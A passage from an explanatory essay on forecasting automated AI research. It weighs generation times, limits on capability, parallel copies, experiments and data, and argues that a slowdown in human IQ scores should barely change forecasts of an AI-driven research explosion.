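Ord explains that even if further tests show that returns hold up at +6 SD and beyond, this couldn't show whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens at every later level. It also depends on the generation time, which is how long a system takes to complete one feedback loop and produce an improvement.

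Imagine that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. The first takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After ten generations and 78 months, AI is about a thousand times as capable as at the start. The future could then take very different courses:

- If generation times keep shrinking by 10 percent, infinitely many generations fit into the first 120 months, which produces a singularity.
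- If every later generation takes 4.2 months, there are ten more by month 120, and AI is about a million times as capable as at the start.
- If ability has a ceiling just above a thousand times the starting level, growth stops almost at once.

The first 78 months are the same in every case. A forecaster who fitted the growth equation to them would find strong evidence of accelerating returns, but couldn't use it to choose between these futures.

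Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines took over research, continue for a while as a very fast exponential, and then level off. He adds that progress could be dangerously fast even without an explosion, since research at ten times the usual speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

AI might level off at a limit on intelligence itself, but Ord describes several other limits that could stop it sooner. Silicon chips or neural networks could reach their best possible performance while a different technology would allow much more. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. The energy and matter within reach could run out, or the AI that started the process of improvement could have a flaw that its successors can't fix. A plateau in machine ability, like one in test scores,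 therefore wouldn't be enough to show a limit on intelligence, and engineers might end it by changing the chips or the learning method.

### Copies, experiments and data

AI can also do more research without becoming more capable. Greenblatt assumes that, in addition to the 1.2 SD of skill, ten times the effective compute brings three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. Two tenfold increases would then allow about 14 times as much work, before counting any gain in ability.

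Some forecasts leave out differences in research talent. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes labour, computing power and a term for ideas getting harder to find, but no term for research taste. In this model, people work only on tasks that AI can't yet do, so once AI does 90 percent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour.

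Extra copies bring diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Model, a hundred times as many coders count as only about ten times the labour. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard growth models still exaggerate what huge numbers of researchers can do, because they allow any speed of progress if there are enough researchers. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

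AI research has the same problem. Some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without shortening each run. Copies of one model also tend to have the same biases, so they may all pursue the same bad idea. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks its timing depends on how quickly people and machines get better at dividing up the work. Forecasters have barely studied that rate of improvement.

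A very able researcher could skip some experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction. Some experiments would still be necessary, because repeating an experiment with a different random starting point gives a slightly different result, so no prediction can be perfect.

Data may run short too. The AI Futures Model has no separate limit on data, and Lifland guesses that adding one would move his predicted dates somewhat later. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On problems without such a check, performance could stop improving even with unlimited computing power.

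### What a Flynn slowdown should change

The slowdown in IQ scores should change these forecasts very little. Neither the growth equation nor the AI Futures Model uses a country's average test score. The figure of 3.7 compares the best researchers with the median researcher at the same companies, so it could stay the same even if the whole population became more or less able. The estimates of how quickly AI improves come from the performance of AI systems.

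A fall in scores could mean fewer people able to do AI research. If average ability really dropped by two IQ points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 146 would fall by more than a third. But the forecasts mostly concern the next decade or so, and most of the people who will do AI research in that time have already finished school. AI companies also recruit from around the world, including countries where scores are still rising. If a forecast extends several decades and assumes that people will still do most of the research, a lasting fall would be a reason to expect slower progress.

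The slowdown also shows that a cause of improvement can stop producing gains, and the same could happen to the methods that now improve AI. But forecasters already allow for this when they assume that ideas get harder to find, and they can estimate how quickly this happens from the history of AI research. They can't use the end of gains from iodised salt to predict when better training algorithms will stop helping.

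If human data showed that returns to research ability shrink among the best researchers, the data would deserve more weight, and a forecaster should lower the factor of 1.53 per SD, at least near the top of the range. To learn whether returns continue above +4 SD, researchers need to test machines that have reached that level, on problems where current results are still far below the best possible.
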